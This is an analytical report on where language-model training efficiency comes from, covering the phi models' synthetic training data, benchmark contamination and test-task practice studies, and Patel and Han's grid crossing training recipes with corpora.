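Strict filtering also becomes harder to sustain as training runs grow. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the amount of web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Suppose training runs double in length each year and the pool of text hardly grows. A filter that keeps the best 10% this year must keep 20% next year to avoid more repetition, and after a little over three years it must keep everything. Repeating the data for four epochs allows two more doublings. Switching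 from unfiltered to well-filtered text can greatly reduce data needs once, but extrapolating that reduction as a yearly rate assumes a supply of good pages that doesn't exist.

Better methods can postpone the limit, as Nemotron-CC did by combining classifiers and rewriting pages. In one test, Su and colleagues replaced four of eight passes over the best pages with rewritten versions. The average score rose from 55.8 to 56.7, while MMLU rose only from 53.4% to 53.6%. Rewriting can continue after the supply of new pages runs out, but the quality of the added text depends on the model that writes it.

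## The phi models: training on textbook-style text

Microsoft's phi models rely on text that a larger model wrote from scratch, whereas Nemotron-CC's synthetic text came from web pages that a language model had rewritten. The series began in June 2023 with phi-1, a small model for writing Python code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary code repositories are poor teaching material. Many files make no sense without other files, or contain little except settings and definitions, and the instructive parts are often buried in long, badly documented functions. They conjectured that a model would learn better from text with the qualities of a good textbook.

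### Three sets of training text

The largest of phi-1's three datasets was filtered code. The team started with over 35 billion tokens of Python from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code, and from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scored the rest, much as FineWeb-Edu's classifier later did for web pages. The filtering kept about 6 billion tokens.

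GPT-3.5 wrote the other two datasets. One consisted of Python textbooks with just under 1 billion tokens. By default, the model tended to repeat the same concepts, so the team varied the topic and intended reader in the prompts. The other dataset consisted of about 880,000 exercises, totaling 180 million tokens. Each exercise describes a short Python function in words and then gives the code.

phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters. In pretraining it made about eight passes over the filtered code and the textbooks, or a little over 50 billion tokens. The team then fine-tuned it on the exercises, meaning that they continued training for a short time on this narrower material. At the batch size they give, the full fine-tuning run covers about 3 billion tokens, or 17 passes.

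They tested the model on HumanEval, which has 164 descriptions of Python functions to complete, and on MBPP, another set of basic Python problems.

| Model | Parameters | Listed tokens | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 billion | 577 billion | 29.3% | 35.3% |
| PaLM-Coder | 540 billion | 780 billion | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 33.6% | 52.7% |
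| WizardCoder | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 57.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | not available | 47% | – |
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 50.6% | 55.5% |

The table's figure of 7 billion tokens for phi-1 counts each token once. With repeats, phi-1 processed about 54 billion. StarCoder therefore processed about 19 times as many tokens as phi-1, compared with the 140 times you would get from the table's figure. StarCoder is also 12 times larger, so by the 6ND rule it took about 220 times as much compute to train.

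StarCoder came out a month before phi-1. A trend fitted only to each model's size, training tokens and score would show a very large algorithmic gain in that month, but Gunasekar and colleagues took phi-1's architecture from CodeGen and call their training methods fairly conventional. Some of the gap between the two models reflects phi-1's narrower aim. It writes only Python, knows little about less common software packages, and does much worse when the instructions contain grammatical mistakes.

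### Most of the gain came from the exercises

To find out what each dataset contributed, the team trained models with 350 million parameters on different combinations.

| Training text | HumanEval | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% | 20 |
| Filtered code | 17.7% | 29 |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% | 33 |
| Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 45% | about 74 |

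The filter clearly reduced the amount of training needed. The model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 20 solved problems, even after about 200 billion tokens, while a model trained on filtered code solved 29 after about 75 billion. The textbooks in the paper's title added only four problems, a difference that could be due to chance. The exercises added about 41, three quarters of the total improvement, with less than 3% of the text. In the full-size model, the exercises raised the score from 29% to 51%.

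This breakdown depends on the order in which the team added the datasets. They didn't fine-tune a model on the exercises without first training it on the filtered code and textbooks, so the exercises may work well only because of what the model had already learned.

The exercises also have the same format as HumanEval, a description of a function followed by the code. Gunasekar and colleagues say the exercises were meant to prepare the model for this kind of task. By the definition used here, that is training on the test task. The benefit may be broader, though, because after fine-tuning the model was also better at using Pygame and Tkinter, libraries for games and graphical interfaces that don't appear in the exercises. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning helped the model organise knowledge from pretraining, but the evidence is a handful of examples.

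### Removing exercises that resemble the test

Gunasekar and colleagues checked whether the exercises contained versions of the test problems. They searched for shared runs of 13 words and found matches for four HumanEval problems, all coincidental. Because that search would miss a reworded problem, they also compared the meaning and structure of the code, ignoring changes such as renamed variables. They then removed the similar exercises and repeated the fine-tuning.

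With the loosest definition of "similar", they removed 354,000 exercises, about 40% of the set. These are the results, alongside StarCoder's with a prompt that improves its score:

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 after pruning | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a similar exercise (116) | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| Without one (48) | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All (164) | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

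The overall score fell by 5.5 points but stayed above StarCoder's, so close copies among the exercises explain only a small part of phi-1's performance. The check doesn't rule out that phi-1 benefited from practice on HumanEval's format, because more than 500,000 exercises in that format remained. The team also pruned only the exercises, not the textbooks or filtered code.

phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder comes from problems that have a similar exercise. On the other 48, StarCoder solved 15 and phi-1 solved 14. The stricter definitions of similarity give the same picture, with the two models within about two points of each other on the unmatched problems. Drawing level with a model 12 times its size is still impressive, but the HumanEval total makes phi-1 look better than StarCoder at Python in general, and these results don't support that.

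A second check supports the same conclusion. A separate team, with no access to the exercises, wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score as significantly higher, but a one-point difference on 50 problems is too small to justify that claim. GPT-4 gave partial credit, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those on HumanEval, where phi-1 led by 17 points.

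### From phi-1.5 to phi-4

The share of synthetic text changed a good deal in later models, and the total amount of training text grew almost two-hundredfold.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens processed | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | 54 billion | About a seventh of pretraining text, all of fine-tuning |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | Over 80% |
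| phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | A minority, no figure given |
| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | About 10 trillion | 55%, plus some of the code |

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method from code to common sense and general knowledge. They kept phi-1's architecture and training text and added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text, generated from 20,000 chosen topics, on subjects such as science and daily activities. The only human-written text in the training data was phi-1's 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

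They also trained a model with the same architecture on filtered web pages and code, with no synthetic text. This comes close to changing only the corpus, but they don't list the web-only model's training length, so the two runs may have differed in length. phi-1.5 scored 37.6% on MMLU, against 30.9% for the web-only model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, phi-1.5 scored 40.2% by writing short programs, while the web-only model scored below 3%. On HellaSwag, which tests continuing everyday scenes, both scored about 48%.

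The next phi models used web text again. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two training phases for phi-3, the first mostly on web pages and the second on a stricter selection of those pages mixed with synthetic text. The developers filtered the data partly to suit the model's size. In their example, a football result might be useful to a very large model but would take up capacity that a small one needs for reasoning.

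Synthetic text was again in the majority for phi-4, if rewritten web pages are included. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives the mixture as 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code and 10% other sources such as books and academic papers. The model was trained for almost 14 passes over the synthetic part. In smaller trials, 12 passes over synthetic text gave better MMLU scores than four passes with fresh web pages filling the rest of the run.

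The same team also trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text and compared it with the largest phi-3 model. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests isolated facts. Abdin and colleagues also found that models trained only on synthetic text made up more answers. Replacing half of the synthetic text with rewritten web pages reduced the TriviaQA gap to 7.7 points. Lessons and exercises evidently leave out many facts that ordinary web pages contain, so phi's data efficiency depends heavily on whether a test measures reasoning or knowledge.

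Microsoft has continued with the same approach. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) credits synthetic mathematics problems in the fine-tuning data with gains of 3% to 10% on AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians. In March 2026, Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which can also read images (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters*, 2026). *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* attributes the largest improvements to filtering data, correcting errors and adding synthetic data.

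### Newly written arithmetic problems

Microsoft itself ran the checks on phi-1. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI ran an independent test, comparing models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a private imitation. People wrote the 1,205 GSM1k problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets for the number of steps and the size of the answers, and paid annotators working under a time limit solved slightly more of the GSM1k problems than the GSM8K ones. A model that does worse on GSM1k is therefore probably overfitted to GSM8K in some way.

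Zhang and colleagues tested every model with two prompts. The standard prompt contains five solved problems from GSM8K's training set, and the alternative contains solved problems from elsewhere. The labels 4k and 128k refer to how many thousand tokens each version of phi-3 can process at once.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points | Gap with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
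| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| phi-3-mini, 4k | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| phi-3-mini, 128k | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| phi-3-medium, 4k | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| phi-3-medium, 128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |

Eleven of the twelve gaps are positive, so the phi models seem somewhat overfitted to GSM8K. The degree of overfitting is less certain, because chance alone can produce a difference of a point or two in any one row, and five of the six gaps are smaller with the alternative prompt. The phi models aren't unusual in this respect, since Meta's Llama 3 8B had a gap of 5.4 points with the standard prompt and 1.3 with the alternative.

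The phi models keep most of their ability on the new problems. phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 50.4% of the problems, not far behind the 54.4% solved by Llama 2 70B, which is about 25 times larger. phi-1.5 did slightly better than Llama 2 13B. Memorised answers can't explain these results, since nobody had published the problems.

GSM1k is much less informative about practice. Zhang and colleagues made it so similar to GSM8K that people trying to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Practice on thousands of problems of this type should therefore raise both scores about equally and leave no gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that practice contributes even to the gaps they found, because leaked questions only partly explained the pattern across models. They suggest that some developers collected training data similar to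 the benchmark or used benchmark scores to choose the final version of a model. Measuring how much of phi's advantage comes from practice would require training other models on the same practice problems.

phi-4 came too late for GSM1k, but Abdin and colleagues tested it on the American school mathematics competitions of November 2024. These took place after the team had collected all the training data, and the team looked at the results only after fixing the model's settings. phi-4 scored higher than several much larger models, which is good evidence against leaked questions. Its training data also included tens of millions of collected problems with solutions, so a high score on another set of competition problems is what either better reasoning or thorough practice would produce. On a different kind of test, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, phi-4 scored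 63%, against 85% for GPT-4o.

### What the token count leaves out

If each gain must be attributed to either the training recipe or the corpus, phi-1's belongs to the corpus, because its recipe was ordinary. But GPT-3.5 wrote the most useful part of that corpus, and could do so only because of its own architecture, training and data. FineWeb-Edu used a stronger model only to score human writing, whereas phi-1 trained on over a billion tokens of explanations and code written by one. phi-1's better data was therefore partly a product of earlier algorithms and compute, which makes its gain harder to attribute than a gain from filtering human writing.

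The token count has the same problem. phi-1 needed 7 billion tokens if each counts once, about 54 billion if repeats count, and far more if the total includes the text used to train GPT-3.5, which generated the exercises. Leaving out GPT-3.5's training text ignores the contribution of its knowledge, but including all of it assigns to one small model training that also served millions of users and could produce many other corpora. The count for phi-4 is also unclear. Microsoft's web page *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision handling everyday vision-language tasks* gives its training text as 400 billion tokens, which is the figure Abdin and colleagues give for its synthetic datasets alone, while the model processed about 10 trillion. phi-4 did more than copy GPT-4o, which its developers call its teacher, since it beat GPT-4o on MATH by 80.4% to 74.6%. Still, no count of phi-4's own tokens includes the text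 used to train GPT-4o.

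## Giving old and new models the same test preparation

Measuring how much of phi's advantage came from practice would require giving other models the same practice. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) ran this kind of experiment on 56 models, none of them phi models. They measured how far newer models led older ones trained with the same compute, then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and measured again. On the two main tests, the lead almost disappeared.

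### Practice and leakage

Contamination gives a model the actual test questions, whereas training on the test task only gives it practice on similar ones. In MMLU, for example, a model must name the letter of the right answer. The corpus is contaminated if it includes a web page with an MMLU question about contract law and its answer. If it has thousands of biology quizzes with options A to D, the model sees no MMLU answers, but it learns to reply with a letter and to match letters to options. Similarly, a leaked problem from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, lets a model recite the answer, whereas 100,000 other word problems with worked solutions teach it to write out the steps and finish with a number.

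Developers mostly check for leaks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes searching 1,535 training tasks for copies and close paraphrases of 3,251 test items, some of them from GSM8K. Such a search wouldn't flag the biology quizzes.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term broadly. It covers putting instructions and responses into the pretraining text (as with Qwen and Olmo 1.7), rewriting part of that text as questions and answers (StableLM 2), and choosing the data mixture by benchmark scores (Gemma and Llama 3). They don't consider any of this malpractice, but *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) classes one version of it, deliberate training on a benchmark's own datasets, as manipulation of the rankings.

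### The comparison of old and new models

The 56 models have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. All are base models, meaning they had been pretrained but, as far as one can tell from their technical reports, not fine-tuned. The researchers included only models with a known number of training tokens, so they could calculate compute as 6ND.

They divided the models at November 2023, because reports began to mention instruction data and similar practices around then. The older group has 34 models from before that month, including the Pythia series, Llama and Llama 2. The newer group includes Gemma, Llama 3 8B and eight models from Alibaba's Qwen series. On average, the groups are only about eleven months apart. Moving the dividing line to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference to the results.

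The regression for each test is

score = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · New.

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is training compute, and c is the log of the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing. Past that point, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, set by α. New is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

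The team then fine-tuned every model for three epochs and tested it again. The practice material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks (30 million tokens) for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions (200 million tokens) for GSM8K. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, such as Llama 2 7B, three passes over the multiple-choice questions add less than one part in 20,000 to the training compute, and three passes over the mathematics problems add about one part in 3,000.

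To check the method, they also took older models, made a fine-tuned copy of each of the larger ones, and compared the copies with the originals. They then fine-tuned both groups to see whether the artificial lead would go away. These are the sizes of the leads in percentage points, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report them:

| Comparison at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
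| The same, after fine-tuning every model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice against older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after fine-tuning every model | 0.6 | 0.6 |

None of the differences left after fine-tuning is statistically significant. The older models gained far more from fine-tuning than the newer ones, and some went from chance level to well above it. A small amount of fine-tuning therefore creates about the same lead that the newer models had, and giving all the models the same fine-tuning removes both leads.

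The fine-tuning settings could have favoured the older models. To test this, the researchers used the best of five learning rates for each newer model on MMLU and kept the original settings for the older models. The estimated difference moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

The models still differ greatly in score after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't simply make them all alike. The regression, which is mostly a function of compute, accounts for 99% of the variation on MMLU.

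### The same questions in another format

The lead on MMLU depends on the answer format, which is further evidence that it comes from practice and not from leaked questions. ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC) and HellaSwag are normally scored by which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both tests in MMLU's style, with lettered options. The table shows how much newer and older models differ, again in points at equal compute.

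| Test | Answer text | Lettered options | Lettered options, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the two differences in the middle column are statistically significant. A model that had memorised the questions should have had some advantage in either format. When the researchers made the reverse change and scored MMLU by answer text, the difference between newer and older models shrank to 0.8 points. So the newer models are better at answering with a letter, but they don't seem to know more of the material MMLU covers per unit of compute.

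Other evidence suggests that answering multiple-choice questions is a separate skill. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested one model's knowledge of facts in several ways throughout its training. The model became competent at completing sentences with the facts after 70,000 training steps, but at multiple-choice questions only after 99,000. This fits DataComp-LM's results on MMLU, where the letter format hid early learning.

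### How cheaply the old models caught up

To measure progress per unit of compute, the relevant quantity for trend estimates, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score reached at each level of compute, once for the older models alone and once for all 56 models, and calculated the area between the two curves. Fine-tuning reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. By this measure, the older models could have achieved a little over 80% of the apparent improvement on each test through fine-tuning that used a tiny fraction of their training compute.

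Another of their results is closer to a compute multiplier than an area is. Without practice, the older models' MMLU scores start to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice questions, this happens at 5.6 × 10²⁰, which is 23x less compute. At Ho et al.'s rate of one halving in required compute every eight months, a 23x saving would take three years. The saving applies only to the point where scores rise above guessing, and may be smaller at higher scores. Someone fitting a trend to MMLU scores from these years could easily mistake the effect of about 20 million tokens of practice questions for years of better algorithms.

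The same mistake can affect comparisons between model families. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 scored higher for its compute than Llama 2, and every Pythia model was at chance on MMLU. After fine-tuning, all three families had similar scores for their compute on both tests. This supports Millidge's view that Qwen's advantage over Llama 2 comes from training text closer to the benchmarks, although he was writing about the later Qwen3. It counts against his guess that a model trained on text like Llama 2's would need orders of magnitude more compute to catch up, since a short fine-tuning run was enough for these earlier models.

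Practice material is training text, so its effect counts as part of the corpus's contribution, not the recipe's. If better recipes or cleaner or denser text had contributed much over these eleven months, the newer models should have kept a lead after equal practice. The regression detected no such lead on MMLU or GSM8K.

### Reasons to doubt that nothing else improved

A lead too small to detect may remain, especially on GSM8K. In a second analysis with a more flexible curve for compute, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report standard errors of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K for the remaining lead. The 95% interval for GSM8K therefore extends about six points either way, so as much as a third of the original 19-point lead could remain after fine-tuning.

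The regression also doesn't account for a disadvantage of many newer models, which are small for their training compute because their developers trained them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B, for instance, took about as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B, and the two score about the same. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the smaller model should have done somewhat worse, so its equal score suggests that its training recipe or text was better in some way that the comparison doesn't capture. However, Llama 3 8B was trained on more text, 15 trillion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2 70B.

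Fine-tuning may also do more than familiarise a model with a test. The method assumes that fine-tuning gives every model enough practice to make earlier differences in practice irrelevant. The main evidence for this is that the older models caught up with the newer ones, but they would also have caught up if fine-tuning had taught them something substantial that the newer models had already learned from better corpora.

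This is a minor worry for MMLU. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the MMLU practice questions are largely reading comprehension, which can't have taught the models much law or biology. It is a bigger worry for GSM8K, because the mathematics practice set is about the size of the exercise set that helped phi-1 so much, and it may well have improved the models' mathematics. In that case the newer models' lead still came from data, but the data did more than prepare them for the test.

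The results are less clear on harder tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran the models on five more benchmarks without preparing new practice material for these tests. The newer models led on all five before fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Gone |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | Gone |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | Down 40%, no longer significant |
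| MATH, hardest problems | Down 33%, still significant |
| MMLU Pro (harder MMLU, ten options) | Down 19%, still significant |

The researchers suspect that the practice material didn't fit the last two tests well enough. It has mostly four-option questions, for example, and when they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the newer models' remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This explanation may be right, but it needs testing, because any remaining lead could be attributed to unsuitable practice material. The newer models may instead be better at hard problems. Fine-tuning on material made for these two benchmarks would help to decide between the explanations.

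Whether preparation counts as progress also depends on the task. Few people need a model that can pick a letter on a multiple-choice question, but many want one that can solve a word problem, and they have no reason to mind that it learned this from practice. However, preparation can weaken a model's other abilities. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that selecting web pages to resemble the ten evaluation benchmarks gave the best results on those benchmarks but weaker abilities more broadly.

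### Later work on equal preparation

The original group has since extended the method to many more tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's own training questions. They then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from an average of 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

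If fine-tuning only added noise or taught narrow tricks, the rankings should not have converged like this. Zhang and colleagues also found that a base model's perplexity before any fine-tuning predicts its score afterwards. This is somewhat reassuring about Ho et al.'s trend, since it suggests that perplexity tracks what a model can do after equal practice, but it's less reassuring about the trends based on benchmark scores. However, the study excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to help more than a fifth of the models, so the agreement may be somewhat overstated. The study also compares rankings, not progress per unit of compute.

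In an independent test, Wang and Heckel at the Technical University of Munich fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. An adjusted score can therefore reflect the evaluator's choice of practice material. The experiment varied the dataset for only one model, so it doesn't show whether changing the dataset would affect the gap between two models as much if both were trained on the same material.

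Wang and Heckel's alternative needs no training set. The model first practises by reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer. It then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded whenever it gives its own most common answer. When Wang and Heckel used only half of the questions for practice, the models did nearly as well on the other half, which suggests that practising on the test questions gives little unfair advantage.

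They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math, a base model for mathematics, and to several versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results at 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned versions beat the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models had the same preparation, the average gap nearly vanished. This compares a base model with its fine-tuned descendants rather than old pretraining runs with new ones, so it replicates the idea but not the original regression.

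One group of models, distilled from the much stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was still consistently ahead after the preparation. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that text from a strong teacher can produce lasting improvements in reasoning that go beyond familiarity with the test.

None of these studies gave the same test preparation to models that differ only in their pretraining corpus. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that corpora with a reputation for quality may do well largely because they contain more practice for the tests. They cite DCLM-Baseline, whose filter was trained on instruction data. A direct test would be to fine-tune DataComp-LM's C4 and DCLM-Baseline models identically and measure how much of the 6x compute multiplier remains.

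## Patel and Han's grid: seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

Each of the 56 models in the equal-practice study had its own recipe and corpus, so even a perfect adjustment for practice can't separate their effects. Doing so requires models that nobody had a reason to release, such as one that pairs a 2019 recipe with a 2025 corpus. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han trained such models for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They chose one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025 and crossed them, which gives a grid of 49 combinations.

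Patel had already argued in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, that progress came mostly from data. He reasoned that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, which would be odd if progress came mostly from training tricks. A competitor can collect data by querying a public model, but can't learn its architecture or settings that way. The short lag is indirect evidence, whereas the grid's results could have contradicted him.

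### What varied and what stayed the same

The oldest recipe is GPT-2's, and the newest is from OLMo 2, a model by the research institute Ai2. Between the two, developers changed the optimiser, the initial parameter values, the way the network represents word order, and several other parts. The first corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, text selected from crawls of the whole web by a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance.

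All the models shared a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a context length (how much text a model can take into account at once). Patel and Han also tuned the learning rates so that an old recipe wouldn't perform worse merely because its settings suited a different model size. These choices make the comparison fairer, but they also mean that the grid captures little or none of the progress made between 2019 and 2025 through better tokenizers, longer contexts and better knowledge of how to set a learning rate.

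Compute budgets ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest budget is enough to train a 29-million-parameter model on about 580 million tokens, and the largest is enough to train a 290-million-parameter model on 5.8 billion.

Each model's score combines its results on the ten benchmarks of OLMES, a testing standard that includes MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and Patel and Han call them relatively easy, as they must be to test models this small.

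### Reading a multiplier off two curves

Patel and Han needed scores at several compute budgets to calculate a compute multiplier. These scores give each combination of recipe and corpus a curve of score against compute, which shows how much compute it needs to reach a chosen score. For example, if models trained on the old corpus reach 43 points with 10¹⁹ operations, and models trained on the new one reach that score with 8.3 × 10¹⁷, the multiplier is 12x. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes the same procedure for measuring data instead of compute. It fits a curve for one reference method and converts every other method's loss into the number of examples the reference method would have needed to reach it.

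The height of the line matters whenever the curves aren't parallel. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, then uses better methods to train another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3. At the 2025 budget of 10²⁵, the reduction would have been only 2.5x, because the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the new ones.

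Patel and Han extrapolated some of their values because the line can extend past the end of a curve. For example, if the 2019 corpus needs 12 times as much compute to match what the 2025 corpus achieves with 10¹⁹ operations, the match is at 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, where they trained no models. The extrapolated values depend on the shape of the fitted curve as well as on the training runs.

### Twelvefold from corpora, under fourfold from recipes

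At 10¹⁹ operations, changing the corpus gave a compute multiplier of 12.0x and changing the recipe gave 3.7x. Patel and Han also give yearly rates, including one for both changes measured together. The joint six-year gain below is that rate compounded.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Per year | Over six years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1.51x | 12.0x | 3.6 |
| Recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x | 1.9 |
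| Both, if the separate gains multiply | 1.88x | 44x | 5.5 |
| Both, measured jointly | 1.57x | 15x | 3.9 |

The article's headline claim is that 3.24x more of the efficiency gains came from data than from recipes. This figure is data's 12.0x multiplier divided by recipes' 3.7x, but dividing multipliers doesn't give the ratio of their contributions. Counted in doublings, data still contributed more, but only 1.9 times as much as recipes, or about 66% of the total.

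A much smaller comparison gives a similar yearly gain. *AutoData* (2026) reports that switching the corpus from FineWeb-Edu to the newer ClimbMix cut training time by roughly 27% in NanoChat, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed CORE score as fast as possible. That is a speedup of about 1.4x, compared with 1.51x a year in the grid, but a single pair of corpora is weak evidence of a trend.

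The joint rate of 1.57x a year is far below the 3x a year that Ho et al. estimated from historical records. The grid leaves out some kinds of progress, but the tiny size of its models may explain more of the gap.

### Why the separate gains don't add up

The joint gain is 15x, about a third of the 44x expected if the separate gains multiplied. Yet Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, citing an additive model that explains 88% of the variance in the grid's scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. The model predicts each combination's score by adding an amount for its corpus and an amount for its recipe to a baseline.

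These results can be reconciled, because the additive model describes points at one compute budget, whereas a multiplier is a distance along the compute axis. Adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute only if every combination gains the same number of points from each tenfold increase in compute, which may not be the case. Suppose the multipliers measure how far compute can be cut from 10¹⁹ operations without losing points. The better corpus alone cuts the run to about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A recipe whose benefit grows with compute may add little at that size, even if it helps a good deal at 10¹⁹.

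An explained variance of 88% is also a weak test for interaction. In a hypothetical grid, recipe and corpus gains could each build up evenly over the six years, with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The gains could overlap more and more, until their combined gain fell short by a factor of three where the 2025 recipe meets the 2025 corpus. An additive model would still explain about 97% of the variance in that grid, because few of the 49 cells are near that corner. An explained variance of 88% is therefore compatible with such a shortfall. It doesn't show an interaction either, since each cell is a single run and the other 12% could be noise.

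Some of the 88% also comes from the model's flexibility. If the model has a separate number for every recipe and every corpus, it has 13 adjustable numbers to fit 49 scores, and would on average explain a quarter of the variance in random scores.

If 15x is right, there is no single correct split. Suppose that both separate gains start from the 2019 combination:

| Order of the changes | Gain from corpus | Gain from recipe | Data's share of the doublings |
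|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus first | 12.0x | 1.25x | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.0x | 3.7x | 52% |

Whichever change comes second is credited only with what remains of the 15x gain. The Shapley rule proposed on Manifund averages the two orders and gives data 72%. Starting from the 2025 combination and working backwards would swap the two rows but not change the average. The 66% calculated from the separate gains is a correct share of a 44x total, but the joint measurement doesn't support that total. The weaker claim that data accounts for at least about half of the gain holds in either order on these numbers.

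### Noise and the choice of tests

Even "at least half" depends on numbers with a fair amount of error. Patel and Han acknowledge that benchmark scores are noisier than loss. They repeated some runs with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and similar choices, and drew error bars of one standard deviation, which would miss the true value about a third of the time. Recipes and corpora would have contributed equally if the corpus multiplier were too high by a factor of 1.8 and the recipe multiplier too low by the same factor. Errors of that size in opposite directions seem unlikely but not absurd, given how few benchmark points separate models at this scale.

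The individual cells deserve more suspicion than the overall trend. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, the largest contrast in a grid with one run per cell was −0.0619, but two repeats under an identical protocol gave +0.0096 and −0.0146. The size of the noise may differ in pretraining, but picking the most extreme result from any grid risks picking noise. Anyone who wants to argue from a single surprising pair in Patel and Han's 49 should rerun it first.

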